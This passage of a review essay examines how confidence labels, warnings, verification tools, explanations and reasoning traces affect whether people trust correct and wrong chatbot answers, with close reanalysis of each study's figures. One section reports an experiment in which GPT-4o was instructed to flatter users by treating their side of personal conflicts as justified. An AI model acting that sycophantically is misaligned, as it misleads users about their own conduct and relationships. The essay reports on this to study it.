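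The 94.7% includes people who check only one answer in a hundred, so it is consistent with the very low click rates in browsing data. On average, respondents neither agreed nor disagreed that they checked only when something seemed obviously false (3.12 out of 5). Although 81% had noticed at least one inaccurate answer in the past month, 95% were at least somewhat confident that they could judge an answer's accuracy.

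Many respondents also considered it important to know when a chatbot was unsure: 79% for health advice, 77% for legal matters, 59% for everyday information and 42% for role-play and games. Respondents did not choose between kinds of indicator in the survey, but Warren and colleagues showed several designs to the eight chatbot users they interviewed. Most preferred a percentage to the words "high" or "low" because it seemed more exact. They also wanted sources, ideally with the relevant passage quoted beside the claim. All eight were under 30, and three were under 18.

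### Labels with nothing behind them

The experiment's 5,151 participants were also regular users of AI from YouGov's US panel. Each looked at one screenshot of a chatbot conversation for at least 30 seconds. The question in the conversation was about caring for a snake plant, the acceleration of a 2 kg block pushed with a force of 4 newtons, or the dose of labetalol, a drug for high blood pressure.

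Half of the answers were wrong. The wrong gardening answer recommended daily watering and direct sunlight, which snake plants don't need. The wrong physics answer multiplied force by mass instead of dividing, and the wrong medical answer gave five times the correct starting dose.

Participants saw one of six designs:

- the answer alone
- a line below it reading "high" or "low" confidence
- the same information in a more prominent chat bubble
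- a confidence percentage, either 85% or 30%
- icons of sources
- icons of sources, with wording that expressed high or low confidence, such as "Plant experts agree"

The researchers varied the stated confidence independently of correctness, so answers marked 85% and those marked 30% were both correct about half the time. Participants had no way of knowing this.

Participants then rated the answer's accuracy from 1 to 5, where 3 meant partially accurate and 4 mostly accurate. Correct answers averaged 3.776 and incorrect ones 3.628. With so many participants, the difference is statistically significant, but it is only 0.16 standard deviations. If the ratings roughly follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen correct answer would get a higher rating than a randomly chosen incorrect one about 55% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

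People can tell correct answers from false ones better on other material. In Nahar and colleagues' study of refusals, false answers scored about 0.8 points below correct ones, also on a five-point scale. The 0.15-point gap here comes from only three wrong answers, and few people know the usual dose of labetalol.

Among participants who saw any expression of confidence, answers marked as high confidence averaged 3.77 for accuracy and those marked as low confidence 3.62. Confidence and correctness each moved the ratings by about 0.15 points, and the two effects did not interact significantly. Adding them together gives approximate averages for the four combinations:

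| | High confidence | Low confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 3.85 | 3.70 |
| Wrong answer | 3.69 | 3.54 |

To participants, a wrong answer marked as high confidence seemed about as accurate as a correct one marked as low confidence. They reasonably gave the labels some weight, since a developer could have had evidence for them. The gap in perceived accuracy between correct and wrong answers would have doubled to about 0.31 points if the labels had always matched the truth, and disappeared if they had always been wrong.

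### Percentages came last

Before participants learned whether the answer was correct, they trusted the chatbot most when it showed a plain confidence label, followed by source icons, and least when it showed a percentage, the format most interviewees preferred. The differences were small: trust was 0.13 to 0.16 standard deviations lower with percentages than with the top two formats. Trust with each of the five indicators did not differ significantly from trust with no indicator.

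Source icons scored highest for perceived accuracy, at 3.79, and percentages and chat bubbles scored lowest, at 3.66. These differences were not significant after correcting for the number of comparisons.

The ranking does not show which format is best. The results for each confidence format combine people who saw high confidence with people who saw low confidence, and "30%" is a starker warning than "low", which alone could have put percentages last. Half of the answers were wrong, so lower trust was not necessarily a fault. A good format would widen the gap in trust between correct and wrong answers, and the four formats that expressed confidence did not differ significantly in how well they did this.

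Participants rated the medical answers as less accurate than the others and trusted them less. Warren and colleagues found no significant interaction between topic and confidence level, either in accuracy ratings or in later changes in trust. They nevertheless suggest that confidence indicators had weaker effects on medical questions, which would be a problem because health is where people most want them.

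### After people learned the truth

On the next screen, participants saw the correct answer and whether the chatbot had been right. They then rated their trust again. Among those who had seen an expression of confidence, trust rose by 0.45 points on a five-point scale if the answer was correct and fell by 1.42 if it was wrong, so the gap in trust between correct and wrong answers widened by almost 1.9 points. The type of indicator no longer made a significant difference.

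All participants also rated how likely they were to use the chatbot. Those who had seen a correct answer averaged 3.58 out of 5, and those who had seen a wrong one averaged 1.76. So people cared a great deal about accuracy, and their ratings beforehand were similar mostly because they could not tell which answers were correct.

One interviewee expected to be furious and give up on AI if a highly confident answer turned out to be wrong. In the experiment, averaged across correct and wrong answers, trust fell by 0.57 points after high-confidence answers and by 0.41 after low-confidence ones. Warren and colleagues interpret this difference as a penalty for confident mistakes and suggest that developers err on the side of low confidence.

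But a label that raised trust at first and then had no further effect would produce the same difference, because trust would fall from a higher starting point. A small interaction between confidence and correctness is consistent with some real penalty. Even so, marking every answer as low confidence would not help people identify the wrong ones.

### Warnings that never change

Many chatbots show the same general warning beside every answer, and these warnings seem to have little effect. *Always Check Important Information!* reports three experiments on AI-generated scientific text in which the type of disclaimer did not change how people perceived the text.

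Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested a more specific warning in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*. They had 2,610 people discuss a conflict from their own lives with a version of GPT-4o instructed to treat the user's behaviour as justified, a kind of flattering agreement that researchers call sycophancy.

One group saw no banner, and the other three each saw a different one, which stayed above the chat throughout. The first banner said that the chatbot was AI and not human. The second warned that the chatbot might agree with users and validate them even when they were wrong. The third repeated this warning and added that such behaviour had harmed people's relationships and well-being.

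The plain AI notice had no detectable effect. The two warnings about sycophancy lowered trust in the chatbot's morals by 0.18 and 0.16 standard deviations. Each also lowered the chatbot's perceived objectivity by 0.11 standard deviations and made people less likely to want to use it again. But the warnings did not significantly change how far people thought they were in the right, or how willing they were to apologise and make amends.

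Ibrahim and colleagues conclude that the labels changed perceptions without reliably reducing influence. The evidence that the labels failed to reduce influence is weaker than their title suggests. With the two stronger warnings, people's belief that they were in the right fell by 0.08 and 0.09 standard deviations, not much less than the fall in perceived objectivity. The 95% confidence intervals extend to reductions of 0.19 and 0.20, and the researchers had decided in advance that an effect of 0.15 would matter, so the experiment cannot rule out a useful effect on this belief. The evidence is stronger for willingness to make amends, where the interval for the strongest warning excludes gains above 0.09.

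The study has no standard of accuracy because nobody judged who was right in the conflicts. The warning was true of this chatbot, but it was the same for every reply, so readers could not use it to tell which replies were flattery or what a fair adviser would have told them.

### Checks that people carry out

Some designs ask people to check the answer in front of them. *Chat but Verify* (Liao and Sundar, 2026) tested this with 477 people and an AI health assistant that gave false information. The assistant's style was either more or less conversational. *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026) describes the four versions of the interface. One had no verification tool, one had a small icon warning that the information might be incorrect, one had an optional button for checking the answer, and one required people to press the button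 before continuing.

People found the more conversational assistant more credible, even when it claimed, for example, that ginger can treat cancer more effectively than chemotherapy. The warning icon did not reduce trust. Trust fell only among people who pressed a button to check, and nearly half of those given the choice pressed it.

People who chose to check may already have been suspicious, a problem that also affects the comparison of checked and unchecked answers in Ding and colleagues' experiment. The required check avoids this problem because people were randomly assigned to it. A more serious limitation is that all the assistant's answers were false, so a tool that made people doubt everything would have looked just as successful. The experiment therefore shows that checking can reduce trust in false answers, but not that it helps people tell them from correct ones. Each of the eight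 combinations of style and interface also had only about 60 people.

The interface in *PaperTrail* gave readers far more to check by matching each claim in an answer to evidence in the papers. Teal cards marked claims from the papers that appeared in the answer, red cards marked relevant claims it left out, and a bar showed how much of the relevant material it covered. The 26 NASA researchers edited two drafts about missions to Mars, using either this interface or the ordinary one with source links.

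As the first section described, the detailed evidence lowered their trust in the model but not their reliance on its draft. Reliance also became less closely related to trust. People who trusted the model more edited less with the ordinary interface (a correlation of 0.57), but trust and editing were almost unrelated with the detailed one (0.06). In a group this small, that change is borderline statistically significant.

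Participants needed time to act on their doubts, but they had about 20 minutes per draft and the system was slow. Over half mentioned the time limit, and one said they relied on the AI more because of it. Participants also rated the detailed interface less usable than the ordinary one (4.48 versus 5.05).

*PaperTrail* did not assess the quality of the edited drafts, so it is unclear whether the unchanged reliance was a mistake. A participant who left a sound draft alone was right to rely on it. Others may have assumed the interface would flag anything that needed changing.

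### How a label replaces checking

People who think a label means an answer has been checked have less reason to check it themselves. One of Warren and colleagues' interviewees took high confidence to mean that the AI had already "double-checked", and added, "So I wouldn't need to do that." Offering people a way to check can have the same effect. *UXer-AI Collaboration Process for Enhancing Trust* (2025) describes a tool that let people view sources, double-check an answer or compare it with others. Several participants trusted the answers more because the tool had these functions, and one felt that tools without them did not care about the truth.

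A label that replaces the reader's own check is helpful if the check behind the label is better. In *Verified, not generated*, Dang and Nguyen (2026) studied such a case in a first-year economics course at a British university. For one half of the course, a lecturer used Google's NotebookLM to turn slides and readings into podcasts, lists of common questions and study guides. A teaching assistant the students knew checked and corrected all of this material, which was labelled "AI-generated and academically verified".

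Some of the 36 students who gave feedback said that the label meant they didn't have to fact-check. "If she says it's okay, then I'm okay," one said of the teaching assistant. Another became more critical and began asking deeper questions. Dang and Nguyen emphasise that the label did not end students' scrutiny, but the comments suggest that it replaced some of it. It is sensible for a beginner in economics to leave this work to someone who knows the subject.

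The exam results were encouraging but difficult to attribute to the label. Dang and Nguyen compared the 85 students who had the materials with 85 from the year before, using the half of the course without the materials as a control. The average mark for the half with the materials rose by only 0.73, while the control's fell by 1.61, giving a relative gain of 2.34 marks out of 50. Without the five lowest-scoring students from the earlier year, this gain was no longer statistically significant.

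The benefit was clearer among weaker students. The share of marks below 60% fell from 23.5% to 10.6% in the half of the course with the materials and rose from 7.1% to 18.8% in the other half, a relative improvement of 24.7 percentage points. The result held without the lowest scorers. But students may have moved revision time from one half to the other. Also, no group received the same materials without the check or without the label, so the extra podcasts and quizzes alone could have produced the whole gain.

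### What makes a label informative

How informative a label is depends first on who did the checking, and people respond strongly to this detail. In *Key Information Influencing Patient Decision-Making About AI in Health Care*, a survey experiment on labels for medical AI, a statement that a health professional oversees the system raised the odds of a higher credibility rating by 60%. High rather than low performance raised them by 45%, but the estimates are too imprecise to show which effect was larger. Giving the system more credibility because of this oversight is useful only if the professional actually examines the output.

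What the person or system checked also matters. The teaching assistant compared definitions, terms and quiz answers with the course documents, so an error in the lecturer's slides could have gone unnoticed. In *PaperTrail*, a claim without a match might be false, or the four papers might not cover it. The software that extracted the claims also made mistakes. In the researchers' tests, it recovered 62% of the claims in one reference set and 88% in another, though an AI model had produced the first set.

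Readers need to know how often the label is wrong. *Fact-Check Your Information (FYI)* (2026) tested an automatic checker for claims in articles based on data. The checker was right in 44 of 45 verdicts on claims that the researchers had verified, but in only 12 of 29 verdicts on misleading claims. It marked most of the misleading claims as verified.

If the checker marked all 17 of the other false claims "verified", that label was correct in 44 of 61 cases, or 72%, which is only a little higher than the 61% of all claims that were true. Its "misleading" label was correct at least 12 times out of 13. The checker's warnings are therefore more reliable than its approval, which is only weak evidence that a claim is true.

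These figures also show how a label can do harm. Suppose a reader finds half of all errors on her own, and the automatic checker independently finds 41%. Of 100 wrong answers, she would catch 50 alone and about 71 with the checker's help. If she stopped checking the answers it marks as verified, she would catch only the 41 that the checker finds. To catch at least 50, she would have to keep checking about 30% of the answers marked as verified.

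A label can also stay in use after the checks behind it have become cursory. Checking the economics materials took about half an hour for each week of teaching, while generating them took almost no time. Dang and Nguyen warn that this could happen if a university produces more material without adding staff time. They recommend recording who checked what, when, and what they changed. Others could also use this record to estimate the error rate.

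### What people want and what helps them

Many of the features people ask for have not been shown to improve their judgement. Warren and colleagues' interviewees wanted percentages, but no way of expressing confidence significantly helped people tell correct answers from wrong ones. The interviewees also wanted passages from the sources next to each claim. *PaperTrail* provided something similar, which made researchers more wary but did not change how much they edited. The orange highlighting in the MIT experiment also lowered trust in whole answers, but nobody tested whether it helped readers find errors.

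The ways people usually check answers may not be the best ones either. In Warren and colleagues' survey, looking online was among the most common methods, and comparing chatbots was among the least common. But in an experiment where people could use both a chatbot and web search, Yazan (2026) found that consulting additional AI sources predicted more accurate answers and that searching the web did not. This is a correlation, so the people who consulted additional AI sources may have been more careful in other ways.

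Yazan also found that the decision to check depended mainly on how much people already trusted chatbots, and much less on the answer itself. An optional button will mostly reach people who check regardless of the answer. A required check would also reach those who trust by default, but it would take up everyone's time on answers that were already correct.

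## Explanations and visible reasoning

Chatbots usually add supporting facts or a chain of steps to their answers, which could help readers notice a mistake or make a wrong answer more convincing. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* tested this in an experiment with 308 US adults, after the small think-aloud study described earlier. Explanations made people more likely to adopt the chatbot's answer, whether it was right or wrong.

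In that paper, Kim and colleagues use "explanation" to mean any text that gives reasons for an answer. The text does not have to describe how the model produced the answer, and readers cannot reliably tell whether it does.

### Explanations, sources and contradictions

Each participant answered eight factual questions, each with two possible answers, such as whether more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. They had help from "Theta", a fictional chatbot whose replies the researchers had prepared with ChatGPT and Perplexity. Half of Theta's answers were wrong. Some answers came alone, and others came with an explanation, three sources or both. Participants could open the sources but not search the web. The table shows how often they gave the same answer as Theta.

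| Shown with the answer | Theta was right | Theta was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

Kim and colleagues chose questions that fewer than half of the people in a pilot study got right, so the wrong answer often seemed more plausible. When the AI gave an answer without an explanation or sources, people adopted wrong answers more often than right ones. Explanations raised agreement with both right and wrong answers. Sources raised agreement with right answers by 6 points and lowered agreement with wrong ones by 10.

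These sources were real, relevant and mostly accurate, so anyone who read them could find out when Theta was wrong. The experiment doesn't show what happens when sources are as bad as the answer. When sources were available, people opened at least one about a quarter of the time. When Theta was wrong, people answered correctly 37% of the time if they opened a source, 24% if they had sources but didn't open any, and 19.5% if they had no sources. If the people who opened a source would otherwise have done no better than the rest, they account for a little over half of the improvement from providing sources.

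Whether explanations or sources help more depends on how accurate the chatbot is. Explanations tend to make people accept answers whether they are right or wrong, which is useful when nearly all the answers are right. In the experiment, people with sources alone answered 53% of questions correctly, compared with 48% for people with explanations alone. If Theta had been right 90% of the time and people had behaved the same way, those with explanations would have answered 72% correctly and those with sources 69%.

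Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. According to the one about Brazil, the country had more than two-thirds of its continent's people, but the populations given were 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, a share of about half. Participants adopted the wrong answer 69.7% of the time when its explanation contradicted itself and 83.3% when it did not. The contradictions arose by chance in the chatbot's text, so the three questions may also have differed from the others in difficulty.

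### False trust in answers to exam problems

Many questions are harder to check than the population of Brazil, which people can look up. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) used mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from the entrance exam for India's top engineering colleges. The participants were high school graduates, who could follow an explanation but would rarely be able to solve the problem themselves. Each judged eight answers from the model DeepSeek R1, half of them wrong, and earned 25 cents for every correct judgement.

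The researchers assigned 25 people to each of five groups. One group saw only the answer, and another also saw the model's reasoning trace, the raw text it had generated before answering. A third saw a summary of the trace, which is closer to what most commercial chatbots display. The fourth saw an argument that the answer was right, and the fifth saw arguments both for and against it. A different model had written these arguments afterwards.

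*False trust* is the share of the answers a person judges correct that are actually wrong:

$$\text{false trust}=\frac{\text{wrong answers judged correct}}{\text{all answers judged correct}}$$

The table adds the gap between the two acceptance rates, in percentage points, as a measure of discrimination.

| Shown with the answer | All answers judged correct | Right answers judged correct | Wrong answers judged correct | Gap | False trust | Accuracy of judgements |
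|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 57.3% | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6 | 47.3% | 53.8% |
| Reasoning trace | 64.5% | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21 | 41.9% | 60.4% |
| Summary of the trace | 58.5% | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15 | 43.6% | 56.2% |
| Argument for the answer | 66.0% | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16 | 43.9% | 58.3% |
| Arguments for and against | 57.3% | 67.7% | 46.9% | 21 | 40.9% | 60.4% |

These numbers do not support the paper's main conclusions. False trust was highest when people saw only the answer, but the introduction reports that traces and one-sided explanations raised it above that level. Traces raised acceptance of right answers by about 15 points and left acceptance of wrong ones unchanged, so people who saw traces told right answers from wrong ones as well as people who saw arguments for and against. The abstract nevertheless describes traces and one-sided explanations as persuasive but not informative.

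The two-sided version and the summary both made people accept more right answers and reject more wrong ones, though Palod and colleagues describe the two-sided version as the only one that did. The summary's effects were smaller. People accepted wrong answers least often with the two-sided version, which matters if accepting an error is much worse than rejecting a right answer.

The experiment is too small to settle the question. Each group made about 200 judgements. Even if all of them were independent, the 15-point difference between the gaps of 6 and 21 points would have a standard error of about 10 points. The differences in false trust are smaller than their standard errors.

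In 83% of cases, participants said the one-sided argument helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer, although a different model had written the argument afterwards. They said the same of the actual trace in only 56.5% of cases. Participants accepted the answer 87% of the time when they found a trace helpful and 36% of the time when they didn't. They were less accurate in judging whether the answer was right when they found the trace helpful (56% versus 67%). But they rated helpfulness after giving their verdict, so some may have called a trace helpful because they had already accepted the answer.

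### How the error rate changes false trust

False trust depends on how many answers are wrong to begin with. If a share p of the answers is wrong, and people accept a share w of the wrong answers and c of the right ones, then

$$\text{false trust}=\frac{p\,w}{p\,w+(1-p)\,c}$$

People who saw arguments for and against accepted 46.9% of wrong answers and 67.7% of right ones. With half of the answers wrong, their false trust is 41%. If they accepted the same shares when only one answer in ten was wrong, it would be

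(0.1 × 0.469) / (0.1 × 0.469 + 0.9 × 0.677) = 0.07.

If eight in ten answers were wrong, false trust would be 73%, even though these readers are equally good at telling right from wrong in all three cases. Someone who accepted every answer would have a false trust equal to the share of wrong answers, which was 50% in the experiment, so the readers' 41% is only a modest improvement.

Within one study, changing p alone would not reorder the groups, because their order depends only on the ratio of w to c. But when studies have different error rates, a lower figure in one may only mean that there were fewer errors to accept.

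### Agreeing with the verdict

*Critical or Compliant?* (Park, Deng and colleagues, 2025) studied moral judgements rather than exam problems with definite answers. People often have an opinion on moral questions before they read any reasoning. Each of 800 crowd workers saw a picture of a social situation with a short description, an AI model's step-by-step reasoning about it, and a verdict on whether the behaviour was acceptable.

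The researchers left some chains of reasoning sound and altered others by removing a necessary step, introducing a contradiction or inventing a detail. Half of the verdicts matched the dataset's label, which reflects what its annotators thought. Participants said whether the reasoning contained an error, then rated from 1 to 7 how much they agreed with the verdict and whether they would trust the system to make similar judgements.

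Trust closely followed agreement with the verdict, with a correlation of 0.82. Its correlation with reporting an error was weaker, at −0.45. The paper's appendix separates the results by verdict:

| Reasoning | Reported an error, verdict matches label | Reported an error, verdict differs | Trust, verdict matches label | Trust, verdict differs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 4% | 27% | 4.45 | 1.97 |
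| Missing step | 31% | 48% | 3.72 | 1.98 |
| Contradiction | 55% | 82% | 3.10 | 1.55 |
| Invented detail | 51% | 78% | 3.02 | 1.43 |

People trusted a model more when it used an invented detail to reach the verdict that matched the label (3.02) than when it reached the opposite verdict by sound steps (1.97). An invented detail lowered trust by 1.4 points even when the verdict matched the label, but changing the verdict lowered trust in a sound chain of reasoning by 2.5 points.

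The table suggests that an unwelcome verdict made people more willing to report errors, but hardly better at telling flawed reasoning from sound. When the verdict differed from the label, people reported more errors in every kind of reasoning, including sound reasoning. They reported an error in contradictory chains 51 points more often than in sound ones when the verdict matched the label, and 55 points more often when it didn't. Park and colleagues say their results don't establish that people stop looking for errors when they like the verdict.

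Missing steps were the hardest errors to find. People reported an error in 39% of chains with a missing step, compared with 69% of those with a contradiction and 66% of those with an invented detail. Missing steps were also the most common fault in the reasoning of the six models that Park and colleagues examined. Readers may have considered some missing steps too obvious to state, which would be a reasonable way to read a person's argument.

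The researchers also varied the tone. Fewer people reported an error when the wording was confident, such as "without doubt" (40.5%), than when it was neutral (47.0%) or hedged (50.4%). Confident wording did not raise trust in the model, which averaged 2.70 with both confident and neutral wording.

These averages seem to include the sound chains, where reporting an error is a false alarm. The average across all four kinds of reasoning is 48%, close to the figures for tone, while the average for flawed reasoning alone is 58%. Some of the drop may therefore come from fewer false alarms. However, Park and colleagues report that the drop was largest for missing steps, so confident wording probably made people miss some real errors.

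### Source passages and AI justifications

In many everyday tasks, readers could check an answer against the document it comes from. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *To Believe or Not To Believe*, compared three ways of helping people do this. They gave 162 members of the public 15 answers to questions about three wildlife conservation articles, such as where a study took place or what it found. On average, 30% of the answers were wrong.

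One group could open the full article, another saw the three paragraphs whose wording best matched the answer, and the third saw an explanation by an AI model. The researchers report how often people accepted answers and how often their judgements were correct. Because 30% of the answers were wrong, the share of wrong answers that people accepted can be calculated from these two rates as (acceptance − accuracy + 0.3) / 0.6. In the group that saw the AI explanation, acceptance was 86.5% and accuracy was 80.8%, so people accepted 59.5% of the wrong answers.

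| | Full article | Three passages | AI explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers accepted | 71.5% | 64.7% | 86.5% |
| Accuracy of judgements | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
| Right answers accepted (calculated) | 91% | 84% | 98% |
| Wrong answers rejected (calculated) | 74% | 81% | 41% |
| Seconds per correct judgement | 46 | 33 | 25 |

People shown passages rejected about twice as many wrong answers as people shown AI explanations. Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups, because most answers were right and accepting nearly all of them led to few errors. If half the answers had been wrong and people had behaved the same way, those shown passages or the full article would have been right 82% of the time, and those shown AI explanations 69%.

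False trust is hard to compare between experiments because it depends on what share of the answers are wrong. In this study, it was about 21% with AI explanations, compared with 44% for one-sided arguments in the exam experiment, yet people accepted just under 60% of wrong answers in both. If half of the answers about conservation had been wrong, false trust would have been 38%.

The instructions probably made the AI explanations more harmful. Irons and colleagues told participants that a different AI would check each answer and explain why it thought the answer was correct or not, but they had asked that AI to justify the answer. It sometimes explained why the answer was wrong anyway, and the researchers kept those explanations. Most participants therefore had good reason to treat an argument for the answer as the result of a check. A model asked to check the answers might have helped them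 more.

People who saw the passages rejected about 16% of the right answers, perhaps because three paragraphs did not always contain enough to confirm a list or a summary. On those longer answers, people with the full article were significantly more accurate than people with AI explanations. On short answers such as a location, accuracy did not differ significantly between the three groups.

### Choosing the less well-supported answer

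Even readers who can see the evidence may care more about other qualities. Until they saw notes about quality, participants in the experiment by Łajewska and Balog described earlier trusted the better of two answers more in under a third of comparisons. The scale also let them trust both answers equally, so they did not necessarily prefer the worse one in the rest.

Some people chose the weaker answer because, according to their comments, it was clearer, gave specific examples or offered practical advice. Sources often determined which answer people chose on factual questions, but several people dismissed them on subjective ones, such as which Marvel film is the best. That is reasonable, since a citation can't settle such a question.

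With the notes, participants switched from the worse answer to the better one in 69 comparisons. Notes that linked individual statements to passages produced 27 of these switches, lists of supporting passages 23, and notes about missing topics 19. Each type of note appeared in 100 comparisons, so the differences could easily be due to chance. The questions also differed between types.

### Persuading readers or letting them check

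*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that an explanation is useful only to the extent that it lets a person verify the answer, and that most tasks don't allow easy verification, whatever the explanation. An explanation that merely persuades should raise acceptance of right and wrong answers alike, while one that lets the reader check a step should widen the gap in acceptance between them.

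The experiments by Kim and by Irons and their colleagues fit this distinction well. Readers could compare sources or passages with the answer, and they needed no outside knowledge to notice when an explanation contradicted itself. Explanations that only justified the answer mainly made readers more likely to accept it. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) found that 80 crowd workers relied too much on AI explanations when these were wrong. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), explanations made people rely more on an AI's predictions without clearly improving accuracy.

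*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared two kinds of task. One used verbal logic questions from the LSAT, the US law school admission test, where a reader can check each step of an explanation against the question's text. People who saw an AI explanation adopted 89% of the AI's right answers and corrected 47.5% of its wrong ones, compared with 62.5% and 27.5% for people who saw only the AI's answer.

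In the other task, people had to work out the missing panel of a visual pattern. Explanations did not make them more accurate than the AI's answer alone did. In a separate experiment with 27 people, explanations raised confidence from 3.61 to 3.81 out of 5, while accuracy went from 49.8% to 48.8%.

A written argument about a written question may be easier to check than a description of shapes. But Cohen and colleagues also used different models, ChatGPT-5 for the logic questions and Claude 3.7 Sonnet for the puzzle explanations, so the logic explanations may just have been better. Each group in the main comparisons had only 20 people.

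The exam experiment fits less well. Its participants could seldom verify the answers, so traces should have raised acceptance of right and wrong answers equally, but they raised it only for right ones. Chance could explain this, or people may have recognised a wrong formula or a confused passage without being able to solve the problem. On problems that participants said they could not solve, those who saw traces judged 59% of answers correctly, compared with 47% for those who saw only the answer.

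Readers who can already check an answer may gain nothing from an explanation. In *Justified or Just Convincing?*, Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026) gave 19 students mathematics problems whose answers they could mostly judge for themselves. The students judged 83.6% of the answers correctly without the model's justification and 80.9% with it. In larger tests with AI models as the readers, the researchers found that adding information from outside the justification, such as a fact-check or the model's other attempts at the same problem, helped to expose errors, but rewording the justification did not.

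Easy access to evidence may also matter. In *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026), 208 people decided whether to use an AI's verdicts on factual claims, with two passages of evidence one click away on the same page. Participants called the evidence their most useful source of information, whether or not they also saw an explanation. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis that summarises the experiment, reports that explanations did not increase over-reliance.

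By contrast, when Kim and colleagues added an explanation to a wrong answer that already had sources, agreement rose from 68% to 77%. Their participants had to leave the page to read a source. Easy access to evidence could explain the difference, although it does not always change what people do. In *PaperTrail*, evidence beside each claim made researchers warier of a draft without making them edit it more.

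People may not choose the format that helps them most. In *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, Lim, Shin and Hong (2026) showed 50 people reasoning in six formats. The most popular, with 26% of the votes, was a plan followed by the steps that carried it out. Plain step-by-step text got 22%. But people located 95.5% of the planted errors in the step-by-step text and only 57% in the plan-first format. They also raised false alarms on 8% of the error-free step-by-step versions, compared with 19% of the error-free plan-first versions.

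Each of these error rates comes from only about 25 judgements. Participants also saw all six versions of the same problem, some with an error and some without, so they could find a mistake by comparing versions, whereas a chatbot's user normally sees only one.

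## How people's confidence in AI answers compares with the answers' accuracy

Most of the experiments on explanations recorded only whether people accepted an answer. In that data, someone who accepts an answer they think is 55% likely to be right looks the same as someone who is certain of it. Researchers who ask for a probability instead can measure calibration as well as acceptance.

Calibration raises three questions: whether a model's confidence matches how often it is right, whether readers' confidence in the model matches its accuracy, and whether people prefer calibrated answers to ones that sound more certain than they should. The first two differ because a model can be well calibrated without its readers being able to tell. Most of the studies below measured the confidence of models or readers, and only one had people say which answers they preferred.

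### Measuring a model's confidence and a reader's

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) measured language models' confidence in their answers and people's confidence in the same answers. It was published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025, but the models it tested (GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o mini) are now several generations old.

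A language model assigns a probability to each possible next piece of text. For multiple-choice questions, the researchers took the probabilities that GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 gave to the letters A, B, C and D, and scaled them to add up to 1. If C had the highest probability, at 0.46, the model's answer was C and its confidence was 46%. For trivia questions, they showed GPT-4o mini its own short answer, asked whether it was true or false, and used the probability it gave to "true" as its confidence.

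Chatbot users don't normally see these numbers. The 301 participants saw only the question and the model's written answer, which usually included reasons. Each participant read 40 questions and estimated the probability that the model's answer to each was correct. On the multiple-choice questions, they then picked an answer themselves.

### The gaps in calibration and discrimination

The table compares the model's internal confidence with people's confidence in its answers. A lower calibration error is better. The discrimination score is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer is given higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, and guessing would score 0.5.

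| | GPT-3.5 | PaLM 2 | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Calibration error** | | | |
| Model's internal confidence | 0.104 | 0.154 | 0.141 |
| People, ordinary explanations | 0.264 | 0.291 | 0.165 |
| People, wording matched to the model's confidence | 0.150 | 0.225 | 0.111 |
| **Discrimination** | | | |
| Model's internal confidence | 0.751 | 0.746 | 0.781 |
| People, ordinary explanations | 0.589 | 0.602 | 0.593 |
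| People, wording matched to the model's confidence | 0.694 | 0.652 | 0.689 |

With ordinary explanations, people gave the correct answer a higher probability than an incorrect one only about 59% of the time, close to the 55% implied by the accuracy ratings in Warren and colleagues' experiment on confidence labels. The models' internal confidence was higher for the correct answer about 75% of the time. The explanations therefore left out much of the information in the models' probabilities that could have helped readers judge accuracy.

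People also overestimated how often the models were right, but the choice of questions may account for some of this. Steyvers and colleagues deliberately included many questions on which the models had low confidence. GPT-4o mini answered 85% of a broad sample of trivia questions correctly, but only 63% of those in the experiment. Someone who knew the 85% figure and gave every answer an 85% chance of being right would have had a calibration error of 0.22, more than the participants' 0.165.

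The selection of questions explains people's calibration error less well for the multiple-choice questions. GPT-3.5 answered 63% of the full set correctly and 55% of the selected ones, a difference of 0.08, while people's calibration error was 0.264. The selection also doesn't explain why people were so poor at telling right answers from wrong ones, because a reader who expected too much of the model overall could still have rated the wrong answers lower.

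People who thought they knew a topic were not much better at judging GPT-3.5's answers either. Discrimination was 0.600 among those who expected to get at least half of the topic's questions right themselves and 0.579 among the rest, and the study found no good evidence of a real difference.

### Longer explanations and matched wording

A second set of experiments varied the length and wording of the explanations. GPT-3.5's long explanations had a median of 115 words and its short ones 34, while the shortest gave only the answer and the model's level of confidence. People were more confident in answers with longer explanations, but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Their discrimination score was 0.54 with the long explanations and 0.57 with the shortest.

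The wording also strongly affected people's estimates, which were lowest for answers that began "I am not sure", higher for "I am somewhat sure" and highest for "I am sure". The researchers had assigned these phrases without regard to the model's real confidence, so in this experiment the phrases gave no information about accuracy. People still relied on them, as people did with the arbitrary confidence labels in Warren and colleagues' experiment.

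If people follow the wording, their estimates should improve when it reflects the model's real confidence. To test this, Steyvers and colleagues kept only the ratings where the wording happened to match the model's confidence. For GPT-3.5, that meant "not sure" for a confidence of up to 65%, "somewhat sure" for up to 75% and "sure" above that. People's calibration and discrimination improved for all three models, as the table shows.

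This was a simulation, because no participant saw a chatbot whose wording consistently matched its confidence. The researchers chose the cut-offs that gave the best results on the same data. Averaged over all the cut-offs they tried for GPT-3.5, people's calibration error was 0.203 and their discrimination was 0.649. Both figures are better than those for ordinary explanations, but the improvements are smaller than with the best cut-offs.

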